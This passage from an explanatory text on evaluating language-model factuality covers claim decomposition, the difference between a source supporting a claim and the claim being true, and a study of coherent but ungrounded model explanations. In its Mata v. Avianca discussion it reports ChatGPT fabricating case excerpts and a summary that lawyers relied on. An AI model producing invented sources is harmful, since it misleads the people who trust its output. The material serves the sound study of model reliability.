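A new measurement is the most independent of the four checks and often takes the most work. For a scanned document, it means looking at the page again and deciding what it is. Seven annotators needed about two years to do this for RVL-CDIP. The original publishers had not defined the categories, so Larson and Leach first had to write definitions, and a different team might have drawn the line between a letter and a memo elsewhere. That boundary contributed more to their 10.5% figure than any other. In physics, a similar problem can come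 from the equipment or from a constant used to interpret its readings, such as Millikan's value for the viscosity of air.

### Single claims, and "supported" versus "true"

These checks are simplest when the answer is one word or number. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, kept to such answers because longer ones often contain dozens of factual claims. The paper leaves open whether a model that becomes more accurate in short answers also becomes more accurate in long ones.

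To check a long answer, a tester can split it into single claims and compare each with a source. Suppose a model writes: "Roberto Mata sued Avianca in 2022 because a serving cart broke his knee on a flight to New York." This contains at least five claims:

1. Mata sued Avianca.
2. He sued in 2022.
3. A serving cart struck his knee.
4. The blow broke the knee.
5. The flight was going to New York.

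Judge Castel's opinion supports the first two claims. It supports the third only as Mata's allegation, because the court never decided whether the accident happened. The opinion doesn't mention a fracture, so the fourth claim is unsupported but not necessarily false. Marking the whole sentence right or wrong would lose these distinctions.

Splitting an answer into claims makes errors easier to locate, but scoring it by the share of claims that are supported can be misleading. If an answer has 20 claims and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is only 36%. A model can also raise its score by adding trivial claims. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 80%, and adding ten obvious facts would raise that to 90% without correcting either mistake.

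Checking a text one claim at a time can miss some errors. If a biography combines the careers of two people with the same name, each claim may still have a supporting source. "The auditors found a shortfall, and the director resigned" suggests that the finding led to the resignation, although both halves could be true and unrelated. A careful tester has to list the suggested causal link as a separate claim.

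A source can support a false claim, because support is a relation between two texts, while truth depends on the world. Claims supported by a good source are usually true. In *Mata v. Avianca*, however, the excerpts that the lawyers gave the court fully supported what their brief claimed about Varghese. A program that compared the two would have found no discrepancy, but ChatGPT had written both the excerpts and the summary the lawyers relied on. Similarly, FutureHouse found that papers supported about half of the official answers it checked, but some of the papers could be wrong, so a supported answer may be false and a contradicted one may be true.

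### Explanations that cohere but do not hold

Published sources are little help in checking a model's explanation of something that has just happened, such as why a particular program now runs faster. The only good check is to measure what changed. Chacón Sartori (2026) did this in two technical fields and argues in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* that a coherent explanation can hide two opposite kinds of failure.

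The main model was Claude Opus 4.5. In each round it read measurements, proposed a cause for the current performance, chose one change and received the result. Chacón Sartori then scored the action and the explanation separately. He counted an action as successful if it improved performance, and an explanation as "grounded" if the quantity it mentioned changed as the model had predicted.

In the first field, the model tried to speed up ten small programs by choosing among 12 instructions to a compiler, the software that translates source code for the processor. Its actions succeeded 72% of the time, but only 41% of its explanations were correct. For one program, it proposed processing several numbers at once to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%,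 so something else must have caused the improvement.

In the second field, the model adjusted the training of a small image classifier, choosing from 24 possible changes. 90% of its explanations were correct, but only 60% of its actions succeeded. In one case, it correctly concluded that a new training method was making learning unstable, but when it limited the size of each training step, the classifier's error measure rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

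Chacón Sartori explains the contrast by how observable each field is. He defines the observability gap as:

gap = 1 − I(O; C) / H(C)

H(C) is the uncertainty about the real causes, and I(O; C) is how much of it the available measurements remove. The gap is 0 if the measurements fully determine the causes and 1 if they contain no information about them. A processor's counters give only indirect signs of what happens inside it, so the model relies on rules of thumb from its training text. Such rules often work even when the reason given for them is wrong. In classifier training, the problem is directly visible in the measurements, but knowing the problem is not enough to choose the right remedy.

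This account is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. Chacón Sartori doesn't calculate the gap for either field or vary how much the model can observe within one field. The fields also differ in how many actions are possible and how much reliable advice exists about them. He acknowledges all this and claims only that observability varies with the pattern.

The scoring may also count correct explanations as failures. If few of a processor's internal causes are measurable, a correct explanation may leave no trace in the counters, so even a model that understood the processor perfectly could score poorly on explanations. Chacón Sartori accepts that this could bias the 41%, but he thinks the difference between the fields is too large to be due to measurement error alone. The figures for the second field may also rest on very few decisions. The paper describes ten rounds of adjustments,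 so 60% and 90% could be six and nine rounds.

He did not measure coherence either, but assumed that every answer in the required format, which linked an observation to a cause and an action, was coherent. The study therefore can't show that more coherent explanations are less accurate, although some of its wording suggests this. It does give clear examples of coherent explanations that measurements contradicted, and one is enough to refute the view that coherence guarantees a correct account of causes.

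Chacón Sartori concludes that understanding requires coherence, grounding, and that the system acts *because of* its explanation. The third requirement comes from epistemology, where a person who has good evidence but believes something for another reason doesn't count as knowing it. His experiments can't show whether the model met this requirement. To find out, someone would have to change the explanation while keeping the measurements the same, and see whether the model chose a different action.
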